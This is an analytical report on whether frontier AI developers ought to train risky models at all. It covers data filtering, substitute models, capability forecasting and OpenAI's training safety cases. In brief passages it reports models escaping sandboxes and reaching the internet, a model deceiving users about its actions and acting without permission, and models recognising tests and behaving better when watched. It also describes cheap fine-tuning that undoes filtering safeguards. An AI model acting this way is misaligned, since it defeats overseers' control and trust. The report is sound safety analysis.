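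Under an HSE rule, if "the very essence or ethos of the business" depends on a particular design, the regulator can't reject that design and so prevent the business from going ahead. It can only ask how to make the design as safe as reasonably practicable. A frontier developer could argue that training the most capable models is the essence of its business.

Other guidance, such as the University of Warwick's advice to its staff, counts stopping an activity as a way to eliminate a hazard. Leathley says employers shouldn't create or use chemicals that they don't know how to handle safely, which is similar to the complaint of the AI company staff who say they can't reliably control their newest models. Safety+Health, an American magazine, describes an accident in which a worker is hurt while taking a sample. The investigators look at the worker's training, the protective equipment and the sampling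 station, but may never ask whether anyone needed the sample. An AI company can make the same mistake if it responds to every escape by improving its sandboxes without asking whether it needed the run.

The case for considering elimination first is stronger for a single model. HSE says its exception for the essence of a business will rarely apply, because most businesses have several ways to achieve their purpose. A company can sell its existing models, improve them or train a different one, so it would struggle to show that its business depends on one training run. The exception would be a much better defence against a demand that the company permanently stop making frontier models.

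HSE also describes a procedure that suits this decision. The company starts with the safest practicable option and must choose it unless the company can show that the option isn't reasonably practicable. If it can show that, it moves to the next safest option, and so on down the list. HSE says companies have no general duty to record every option they considered, but it finds it hard to see how they could justify their choice without mentioning the ones they rejected. A developer that followed this procedure would have to list not training the model as an option and justify any decision to reject it. It could reject that option if the sacrifice were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

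This is an argument from good practice, and the legal duty behind it is fairly loose even in British workplaces. The 2000 code described the nine principles as general rather than prescriptive. HSE later withdrew the code, and the Hazards Campaign (2016), a workers' safety group, complained that the replacement guidance didn't mention the duty to follow the principles. The duty remains in the Regulations.

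### How AI researchers have used the hierarchy

Only a few researchers seem to have applied this kind of ranking to frontier AI, and their rankings mostly start after the decision to train. Ziosi and colleagues use three steps from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to product safety: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. This order is based on the guide's assumption that protection built into a product is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions.

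Ziosi and colleagues rank AI measures in a similar way, starting with the training data and moving outward to the model, the system around it and the wider world. Their highest-ranked measure is therefore filtering dangerous material out of the data, which assumes that a model will be trained. They also exclude security, so their comparison omits the risk of theft, which is one of the main reasons not training a model is safer than withholding it.

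Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, come closer to the question. They call eliminating hazards the first line of defence, but accept that the complexity of frontier AI may make it impossible. Their main criticism is that safety cases for AI tend to start at deployment and argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the safety argument. They want managers to consider the possible harms of a new model architecture before developing it, which is close to asking whether to train the model at all.

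*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also recommends that developers do most of their risk analysis before the final training run. The developer sets a limit on acceptable risk, works out which controls each level of capability would require, and pauses development if it can't achieve them. This nearly reverses the hierarchy's order, because the developer stops only if the controls fall short. The two approaches may lead to the same decision when the evidence is good, but it is often poor before the model has been trained. A developer following the framework could then go ahead on an optimistic forecast of its controls, while one that started with elimination would first have to justify creating the hazard.

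## Can a narrower or less capable model be trained instead?

A developer that gives up a dangerous model may be able to train a safer one that does much of the same work. In workplace safety this is called substitution, and it ranks just below elimination. The substitute could be a general model that lacks certain dangerous knowledge, a model with a narrow task or no goals of its own, or a less capable model.

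### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, so a developer can remove dangerous documents from the data beforehand. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology related to weapons. They trained several language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards.

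The filter used a list of 6,178 scientific terms that an existing model had extracted from papers on the dangerous topics. The strict version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version used a second model to check the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and kept those the model classified as harmless. Even the most elaborate version added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

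O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Each question has four answers, so guessing at random should score about 25%, but a model that always picks the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

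| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Gentler filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Weapons-related biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the second test, but they still beat guessing by around ten points on multiple choice, perhaps because some test-taking tricks still work after filtering. Filtering reduced general knowledge only slightly.

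The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training the finished models further on a chosen dataset. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about weapons-related biology. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Running 10,000 steps costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such attack at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can cheaply run thousands more, but they expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The need for such data might stop an amateur,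 but a state weapons programme could already have it.

The filter also fails if someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they lacked the facts but could still read and use them. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, largely prevented the models from using the abstract. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

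O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the right passage may not need the model. This is true of a single fact, but less convincing for a long laboratory project, where a capable model could combine dozens of papers and help work out why an experiment had failed.

Anthropic has also tried filtering, with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Their model's score on a harmful-knowledge test fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless capabilities. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the score above the 25% expected from guessing, but it amounts to about three more wrong answers per hundred questions. They left resistance to fine-tuning for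 later work.

They also found that a filter can test well and still fail. When they added the classifier that was best at sorting artificial test documents to the real filter, the trained model's dangerous knowledge rose slightly. A developer therefore has to test the trained model as well as the filter.

More precise filters seem to work much better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other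 subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained the model against medical text during pretraining, in addition to filtering. An attacker then needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to undo the effect in a one-billion-parameter model. This is encouraging, but 20 times $50 is still only $1,000. The comparison is very rough because the two experiments used different models and subjects.

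Filtering a subject out of a model's training data reduces the risk that the general public, approved users or thieves will use the model to cause harm with that subject. It does much less to reduce the risk from testing and internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used hacking skills, so a model trained without virology could have carried out the same attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies, since models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how AI systems could deceive or sabotage their developers. That might reduce the risk of scheming, but it is still only a proposal.

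A developer that filters a subject out of the training data gives up the model's help with that subject, including for legitimate uses. O'Brien and colleagues' list of filter terms includes ordinary medical topics such as "memory b cells" and "immunosuppressive therapies". In one of their checks, more than half of the documents the list flagged were harmless. They suggest that a developer hosting its model could recover some of the benefit by letting the model consult a database of sensitive material only when a trusted user is asking. This relies on the filtered model's ability to use information it is given in the prompt, which an attacker can also exploit.

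### Evo 2 and the viruses it never saw

Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, is the best-known case of filtering training data in a model that scientists use. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed it with partners to predict the effects of genetic changes and help design new sequences. The model was trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs from all forms of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants.

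The exclusion worked on the model as released. BioNews reported in *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* that Evo 2 produced only random DNA when users asked it for human virus sequences. The exclusion also made the model worse at predicting the properties of human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*.

These limits may not last, because anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viruses left out of its training data. Maiwald and colleagues report that this improved some of the abilities the developers had meant to limit. But nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost ability came back.

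*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that the excluded knowledge returned quickly in some cases, such as when the model generalised from one viral species to others in the same genus. It also found signs that the filtered model's internal representations already held some useful information about viruses, which a simple statistical method could extract.

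Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 on filtered and unfiltered data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As size increased, the unfiltered models improved on both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models got 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones.

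Fine-tuning on the missing viruses then restored nearly all of the lost performance, and cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues hoped the expense of obtaining data would slow an attacker, but most of the relevant protein data is public. The tests measured prediction, and nobody yet has a good way to estimate a model's ability to cause harm from those results.

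GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse of open biological models but doesn't block it. It adds that general language models can help people remove the safeguards. An attacker who doesn't know how to fine-tune a DNA model may soon be able to ask a coding agent to do it. Filtering an open model therefore delays misuse, but probably by less each year. Filtering is a better safeguard for a hosted model, because the developer can refuse to let customers retrain it.

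### Models with a narrow task or no goals of their own

Evo 2 and ESM-2 are also examples of the second kind of substitute, whatever their training data. They work with DNA and protein sequences and have no tools for browsing the web or attacking a company's servers. A developer that trains such a model avoids nearly all the risk that it escapes during training, testing or internal use. The model can still be misused or stolen, but the resulting harm is limited to its field. The customer loses a general model's help with other work, such as writing software or planning the experiment.

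Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that narrow systems could together be as useful as a general one. He called the idea comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources, and other services help develop new ones. Society could then automate almost any work, including AI research, without building one agent that pursues long-term goals across all of it.

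Companies have built some products like this, but they run on general models. Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, is close to what Drexler meant by a service, although it runs on Mythos 5. The narrow product limits what customers can do, but Anthropic still has to train, test and guard the general model. Drexler's proposal would reduce the risks that come with a general model only if the developer also made the system behind the product narrow.

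*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes a more radical design. Its "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities instead of a single confident answer. The system could help scientists choose experiments. It could also supervise ordinary AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

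Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the design. Since then, the leading companies have mostly pursued more autonomous systems instead, and their 2026 models work for hours on their own with software tools. Before a developer could replace its next model with a Scientist AI, it would need evidence that the design works at a useful scale and that training it to answer well doesn't also give it goals.

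If the design works, it would mainly reduce the risk from training, testing and internal use, because a system without goals has no reason to break out of a sandbox or corrupt its successor. It would do little about misuse, because an accurate answer to a question about making a pathogen is dangerous whether or not the system has goals. A developer would still need filters, access limited to approved users, or filtered training data. The main benefit lost is that people would have to do the work that an agent now does for them.

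### Models that are simply weaker

The easiest substitute to build is a less capable model of the usual kind. OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost. If that is right, many customers would lose very little by using Sol, and a developer that chose not to train a model in Astra's class could still have a good product to sell.

The same closeness is a reason for caution, because OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and a model that comes close to Astra in general may also come close to it at hacking. An overall comparison can't show whether it does, so a developer has to test the weaker model for the particular ability it is worried about. It may find that the weaker model keeps most of the usefulness and most of the danger.

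A weaker model's lower price can also help an attacker. In a made-up example, a strong model succeeds at an attack 30% of the time, and a weaker one succeeds 10% of the time at a fifth of the price. The attacker can then make five attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the strong model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The lower price helps less when a failed attempt alerts the victim, and it doesn't help when the weaker model can't do the task at all.

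A substantially weaker model reduces the risk on all six pathways. It is less useful to a thief or a hostile customer, and probably less able to escape, since OpenAI's earlier models stopped at restrictions that a later one got past. The drawback is worse performance on the hardest tasks, such as solving new scientific problems or finding flaws in software that weaker models have already searched.

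A weaker model adds the least risk when others have already published something equally dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues say that open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by six to twelve months. A developer that stayed a year behind the frontier would therefore add little to what attackers could already get, but would probably lose many customers.

| Substitute | Pathways that shrink most | Main benefit lost |
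|---|---|---|
| General model with filtered data | Approved users, general public and theft, for the filtered subject | Legitimate help with that subject |
| Specialised scientific model | Training run, testing and internal use | Work outside its field |
| Scientist AI | Training run, testing and internal use, if the design works | Tasks that people delegate to agents |
| Weaker general model | All six, by an amount that depends on how much weaker it is | The hardest tasks |

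OpenAI trained both Sol and Astra, so Sol is not a full substitute for Astra in this sense. The risks from Astra's weights and internal use remain, no matter how many customers choose the cheaper Sol.

### Does general ability bring dangerous ability with it?

One objection to filtering dangerous material out of the training data is that a capable model will work it out from everything else it knows. Cybersecurity is the clearest example, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive skills as an open question. Removing enough data to prevent hacking might well leave the model bad at programming.

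The objection has some force in biology and chemistry too. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model might combine general chemistry with unrelated optimisation methods to help with a harmful synthesis, although neither subject is dangerous by itself. Models can also learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some basic French from a few stray phrases in its English training documents. A filter that misses a small fraction of the dangerous text might therefore leave enough for a model to learn from.

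In experiments so far, filtering became more effective as the models grew, both in Rathi and Radford's work on medicine and in Maiwald and colleagues' work on viruses. But their largest models had 1.8 billion and 3 billion parameters respectively, and a frontier model may be able to make inferences that these models could not.

Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but won't hold up as models become more capable. He worries that companies treat it as a robust solution. His view is consistent with the paper's experiments, which measured the knowledge in the models themselves, because he is also worried about what models can do with dangerous material that somebody gives them.

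Filtering the training data seems to work better when the danger lies in specific facts than when it lies in general skill. It is promising for biological weapons, where some of the difficulty is knowledge that only a small part of the training data contains. It is a poor choice against hacking, for which training a weaker model or none at all is more reliable.

### Can people extend a narrow model with tools?

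A search tool can supply the facts that a filter removed. A short program can turn a model that only answers questions into something like an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers. A coding agent can also run a DNA model for someone who doesn't understand it, so two systems that look acceptable separately may be dangerous together.

How serious this is depends mostly on who holds the weights. A developer that hosts the model can decide which tools it connects to, block repeated requests that seem to come from an agent, and refuse fine-tuning. It can do none of these once the weights are released or stolen. Someone who stole a Scientist AI might need to add only a simple program and a goal to make it dangerous.

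Narrow models are therefore safer mainly while their developers keep control of them, so they still need good protection against theft. Developers should also test them with the tools people are likely to attach. Testing the model alone would have made O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models look much safer than they were.

### Does the substitute need a frontier model first?

Developers make many small models by distilling larger ones. The Frontier Model Forum describes how a developer could distill a frontier model into specialist models, such as one that excels at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge to develop a biological weapon. It considers the method exploratory because nobody knows how well it prevents the missing abilities from returning. A developer would also have to pay for several specialists to replace one general model.

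A bigger problem is that distillation doesn't let a developer avoid a dangerous training run. To distil a new frontier model into a smaller specialist, the developer first has to train the frontier model, with all the risks of the run, and keep its weights at least until the specialist is ready. It can then release the specialist instead of the frontier model. Deleting the frontier model afterwards would limit the risk of theft, but the developer would have a strong commercial reason to keep it.

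Maiwald and colleagues describe another method with the same problem. During training, the developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small set of the model's parameters and can remove them before release. One run produces a safer model for the public and a full version for trusted users. This is useful for restricting access, but the full version exists and someone can steal it.

The objection doesn't apply to every substitute. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, and the larger models they used for tasks such as building the filter and writing test questions already existed. A developer can also distil a model it already has, which doesn't create a new frontier model. The result will usually perform worse than a specialist distilled from the next generation would, and that lost performance is one of the downsides of not training the next generation.

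## Can the decision be made before the model's capabilities can be measured?

Forgoing training removes more risk than any other option, but the developer has to make that choice when it knows least about the model, because there is nothing yet to test. Once staff can test the model, its weights are already on the company's computers, where someone could steal them.

Even an update to a familiar model can behave worse than its predecessor. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model deceived users about its actions more than GPT-6 Astra did, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, but it learned about these problems only by testing the new model.

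### What developers can predict

Developers can forecast a model's average error much better than its behaviour. A model's loss in pretraining measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text, on average. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *L* | The loss |
| *E* | The loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because some text is unpredictable |
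| *N* | The number of parameters in the model |
| *D* | The number of tokens it trains on |
| *A*, *B* | How much loss comes from the model's limited size and from its limited data |
| a, b | How quickly those two parts shrink as *N* and *D* grow |

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues with popularising this form. Researchers train many small models, find the values of *E*, *A*, *B*, a and b that best fit the results, and then enter the planned model's *N* and *D*.

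Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* calculations. If the developer splits its computing power optimally between model size and data, the avoidable part of the loss, *L* − *E*, is proportional to computing power raised to the power −ab/(a + b). If a and b are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, so a trial run with 1% of the planned computing power would have about twice the avoidable loss of the full run.

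A good forecast from small models takes many training runs. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. They couldn't find a reliable law with only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. With 64 they could see one, but they needed 256 to make it accurate. Small models are the hardest to tune. About 8% of the settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

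They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss to larger models. Their largest model was tiny by frontier standards, so the experiment is better evidence about how to run small trials than about how far the forecasts can be extended.

### Why particular abilities are harder to forecast

The loss changes smoothly because it averages over an enormous number of predictions. A dangerous ability may affect only a few of them, so the loss may barely change when the model acquires it.

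Many tasks also require a model to get several steps right in a row. Suppose an attack has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time succeeds in about 3% of its attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds in about 35% of attempts, and at 99%, in about 90%. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden jump in the ability to carry out the attack.

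*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) cites a finding that accuracy on a task may stay at the level of guessing until the loss falls to a certain point. It also describes an earlier study that claimed to predict accuracy from loss, but only averaged over many carefully chosen tasks. Such an average is little help to a developer who wants to know whether its next model will be able to hack into a power company.

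OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 was one of several early efforts to forecast task performance from the scale of training. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) notes that performance often had a noisy relationship to model size, data and computing power. Later researchers mostly tried to predict performance from pretraining loss instead.

Lourie, Hu and Cho checked how often this works by reanalysing results on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, larger models did worse, performance rose and then fell, the results were too noisy, there was no trend, or the ability appeared suddenly. Results on the same task could also differ between studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one study found a clean trend and the other found that performance went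 up and down.

The 39% figure doesn't apply directly to dangerous abilities, because the tasks were ordinary academic tests. Some of the failures may also come from how the experiments were designed. One task seemed to have no trend in a study whose models were too similar in loss, but showed one in another study with a wider range of losses. Better methods might therefore make more tasks predictable. For now, a developer would need to show that its forecasts work for the ability it is worried about, and it can do that only with models it has already trained.

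Lourie and colleagues (2026) also cite a more encouraging result from 2025, which found that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. A developer could use this to predict that a new model will resemble an existing one with the same loss. But the developer can't make this comparison if no existing model has reached the loss forecast for the new one. Developers also tend to change their training data between generations.

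### Abilities that come from later training

Even a perfect forecast of the pretraining loss would not cover what the model learns after pretraining. Reinforcement learning can greatly increase what a model can do, for example by teaching it to reason at length, without lowering its pretraining loss.

OpenAI's models are good evidence that pretraining loss alone can be a poor guide to capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that OpenAI's published measurements show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Anyone who judged the newer models by their pretraining loss alone would have expected them to be about as capable as GPT-4.

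This would have been hard to foresee when OpenAI decided to train GPT-4. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that its researchers first became confident in mid-2023 that they could scale up the training of reasoning models (Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*). By then GPT-4 was already on sale. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* later acknowledged that advances in reasoning can improve models "sometimes without major new training runs".

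A developer deciding whether to pretrain a model therefore has to consider what people might do with the weights for as long as they exist, including with training methods that nobody has invented yet. This is a reason to leave a wide safety margin before pretraining and to make a separate decision before each large reinforcement learning run.

### Can computing power or perplexity stand in for a test?

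The simplest substitute for measuring a model's abilities is to measure the computation used to train it. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations. The developer knows this number before the run starts, and an outsider can check it against records of chip use, so it is also a convenient measure to use in laws.

The main weakness of a limit on computing power is that training methods keep improving. If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given level of ability, a model trained just under the limit is as capable as one that previously needed almost twice the limit. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, writing in a personal capacity, makes this objection and thinks perplexity is a better measure than computing power alone.

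Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026 with its own scores. The score is log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss, so lower is better. The last column of the table converts it into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects | Typical probability of the correct token |
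|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 converses fluently | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 reasons usefully in written steps | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics | 45% or more |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | Further major abilities, not yet known | About 50% |

OpenAI links these small differences in average prediction to very large differences in ability. Pachocki says it wasn't clear beforehand that those abilities would appear at those scores, and he doesn't know which to expect next.

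He wants developers to agree on a limit, set by perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would have to define "well enough" by a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He did not propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's chief executive and president have since proposed similar limits across the industry.

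A perplexity limit has two advantages for a decision made before training. It accounts for more efficient pretraining methods, because any method that improves the model's predictions also lowers its perplexity. A developer can also use scaling laws to forecast the model's perplexity and compare it with the limit before starting the run.

One of the four problems Pachocki himself lists is that scores are hard to compare across developers, who use different training data and test their models on different texts. OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Greek site Infocom. A score on software code could also miss progress in biology. The comparison problem seems solvable, since Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, divided the text into tokens the same way, and reported a score of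 0.819.

Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Lower scores are only correlated with new abilities, and thezvi points out that nearly everything else about the models was improving at the same time. After GPT-4, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and some commentators worry that the published scores don't correct for this.

His third problem is that perplexity doesn't measure gains from later training, as GPT-5.2 illustrates. This is the most serious objection to using perplexity as a safety limit, because a company could stay above the limit for years while its models became much more dangerous.

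The last problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, the *E* in the scaling law, so it is unclear how large an improvement a given drop represents. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 removes about 15% of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.3, but about 44% if the minimum is 0.6.

A forecast score lower than any existing model's is a good reason to demand more precautions before training, but a forecast within the range of existing models' scores is much weaker evidence that the model will be safe.

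### Trial runs and tests at checkpoints

A developer can also learn about a large training run by doing a smaller one first. OpenAI did this while its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold in August 2026, to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment.

A small run can show, for example, that a training task rewards cheating, and staff can then fix the task before a stronger model learns from it. It may not reveal failures that appear only in more capable models. Small runs may add little expense, since developers already do many of them. Lourie and colleagues cite estimates that experiments, not final training runs, account for most of the cost of developing a model.

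Tests at checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training, avoid some of this uncertainty because they examine the model itself. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. "Effective" computing power also counts gains from better methods. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how testers would first train a copy to be good at the dangerous task, to see what the model was capable of. OpenAI would continue developing a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "high" or lower on a scale that went up to "critical".

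How often to test depends on how quickly abilities can appear. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power. It therefore argues that something important could change within a threefold increase or less, and that OpenAI's spacing between tests was better than Anthropic's at the time.

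Even when staff test the model at every doubling, the second half of a run can pass without a test, because a model tested at the halfway point doesn't reach the next doubling until the run finishes. A developer worried about sudden changes should also test at shorter, fixed intervals during that half.

A model may also recognise a checkpoint test and behave better than it otherwise would, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as models improve. The weights already exist by the time of a checkpoint test, so stopping training at that point can't undo an earlier theft or escape.

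### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its models in training reached the internet, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether to continue a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins and colleagues explain that safety cases in older industries typically support a decision to deploy a system in a particular setting, so OpenAI is applying the idea earlier, during training.

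The documentation has to cover how the company aligns, contains and monitors the model. Under the guidelines, staff repair training tasks that reward cheating. They also use checkpoints from the run to attack the company's sandboxes and find weaknesses, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders aren't given the model's written reasoning, since a model rewarded for its reasoning might learn to disguise it. Developers should also track how often the model recognises tests, and set a rate at which this blocks the run.

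*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's review process. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company also needs a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

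These rules are an improvement on continuing until a test looks bad. The individual veto is particularly useful, because one sceptical reviewer doesn't need to persuade the others. But all the reviewers work for the company, and OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. It calls a full safety case an aspiration, and says the complexity that emerges at each new level of ability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

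thezvi doubts that following the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, though he thinks it would be far better than current practice. He would also count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. This seems right, since an attempt that fails against today's sandbox shows what a stronger model might do.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which starts after pretraining has finished, so they can't help a developer decide whether to create the weights. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before release, but all of pretraining falls within the research stage. A developer that wanted the full benefit of not training a model would need a similar review before pretraining began.

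### When is a trial worth its cost?

A simple example shows how much a trial run can help, even if it is often wrong. Suppose a planned model would bring benefits worth 8, in any unit, but has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would also cause harm worth 50. The expected value of training it is 8 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, and the value of not training it is 0. Without more information, the developer should not train it.

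Now suppose a small trial costs 0.1 and flags 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and the developer trains a model only if the trial doesn't flag it.

| The model is | Chance | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and not flagged | 72% | 8 | 5.76 |
| Safe but flagged | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous and flagged | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous but not flagged | 6% | 8 − 50 = −42 | −2.52 |

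The contributions add up to 3.24, or 3.14 after subtracting the cost of the trial. Without the trial, the developer should not train the model, but the model is worth training if it passes. A model that passes has a 6 in 78 chance of being dangerous, or about 8%.

If the trial catches a share *c* of dangerous models, the expected result is 5.76 − 8.4 × (1 − *c*) − 0.1, which is positive only if *c* is more than about 33%. Below that, the developer does better by skipping the trial and not training the model.

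The developer also has to know how reliably the trial identifies dangerous models, and there are few past models to check it against. Suppose the developer runs the trial on three past models that turned out to be dangerous, and it flags all three. A trial that catches only 37% of dangerous models would still flag all three about 5% of the time. A perfect record on three models therefore barely supports the claim that the trial is good enough, and the next model may fail in a way that none of those three did.

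The trial must be much more reliable if a dangerous model would do more harm. If the harm were above about 102, instead of 50, a trial that caught 70% of dangerous models would no longer justify training. If it were 1,000, the trial would have to catch more than 97%. Small trials are unlikely to be that reliable, so they are better suited to deciding whether to train models whose worst failures would be serious but limited.

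### Train by default, or wait by default?

A developer often has to decide with little evidence either way, so its default matters. It can train unless there is evidence of danger, or wait until there is evidence of safety.

Company policies have tended to allow training by default. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies under which developers test their models and halt development if their safeguards can't manage the risks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) instead puts the burden of proof on developers, arguing that they should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's September guidelines do the same for reinforcement learning.

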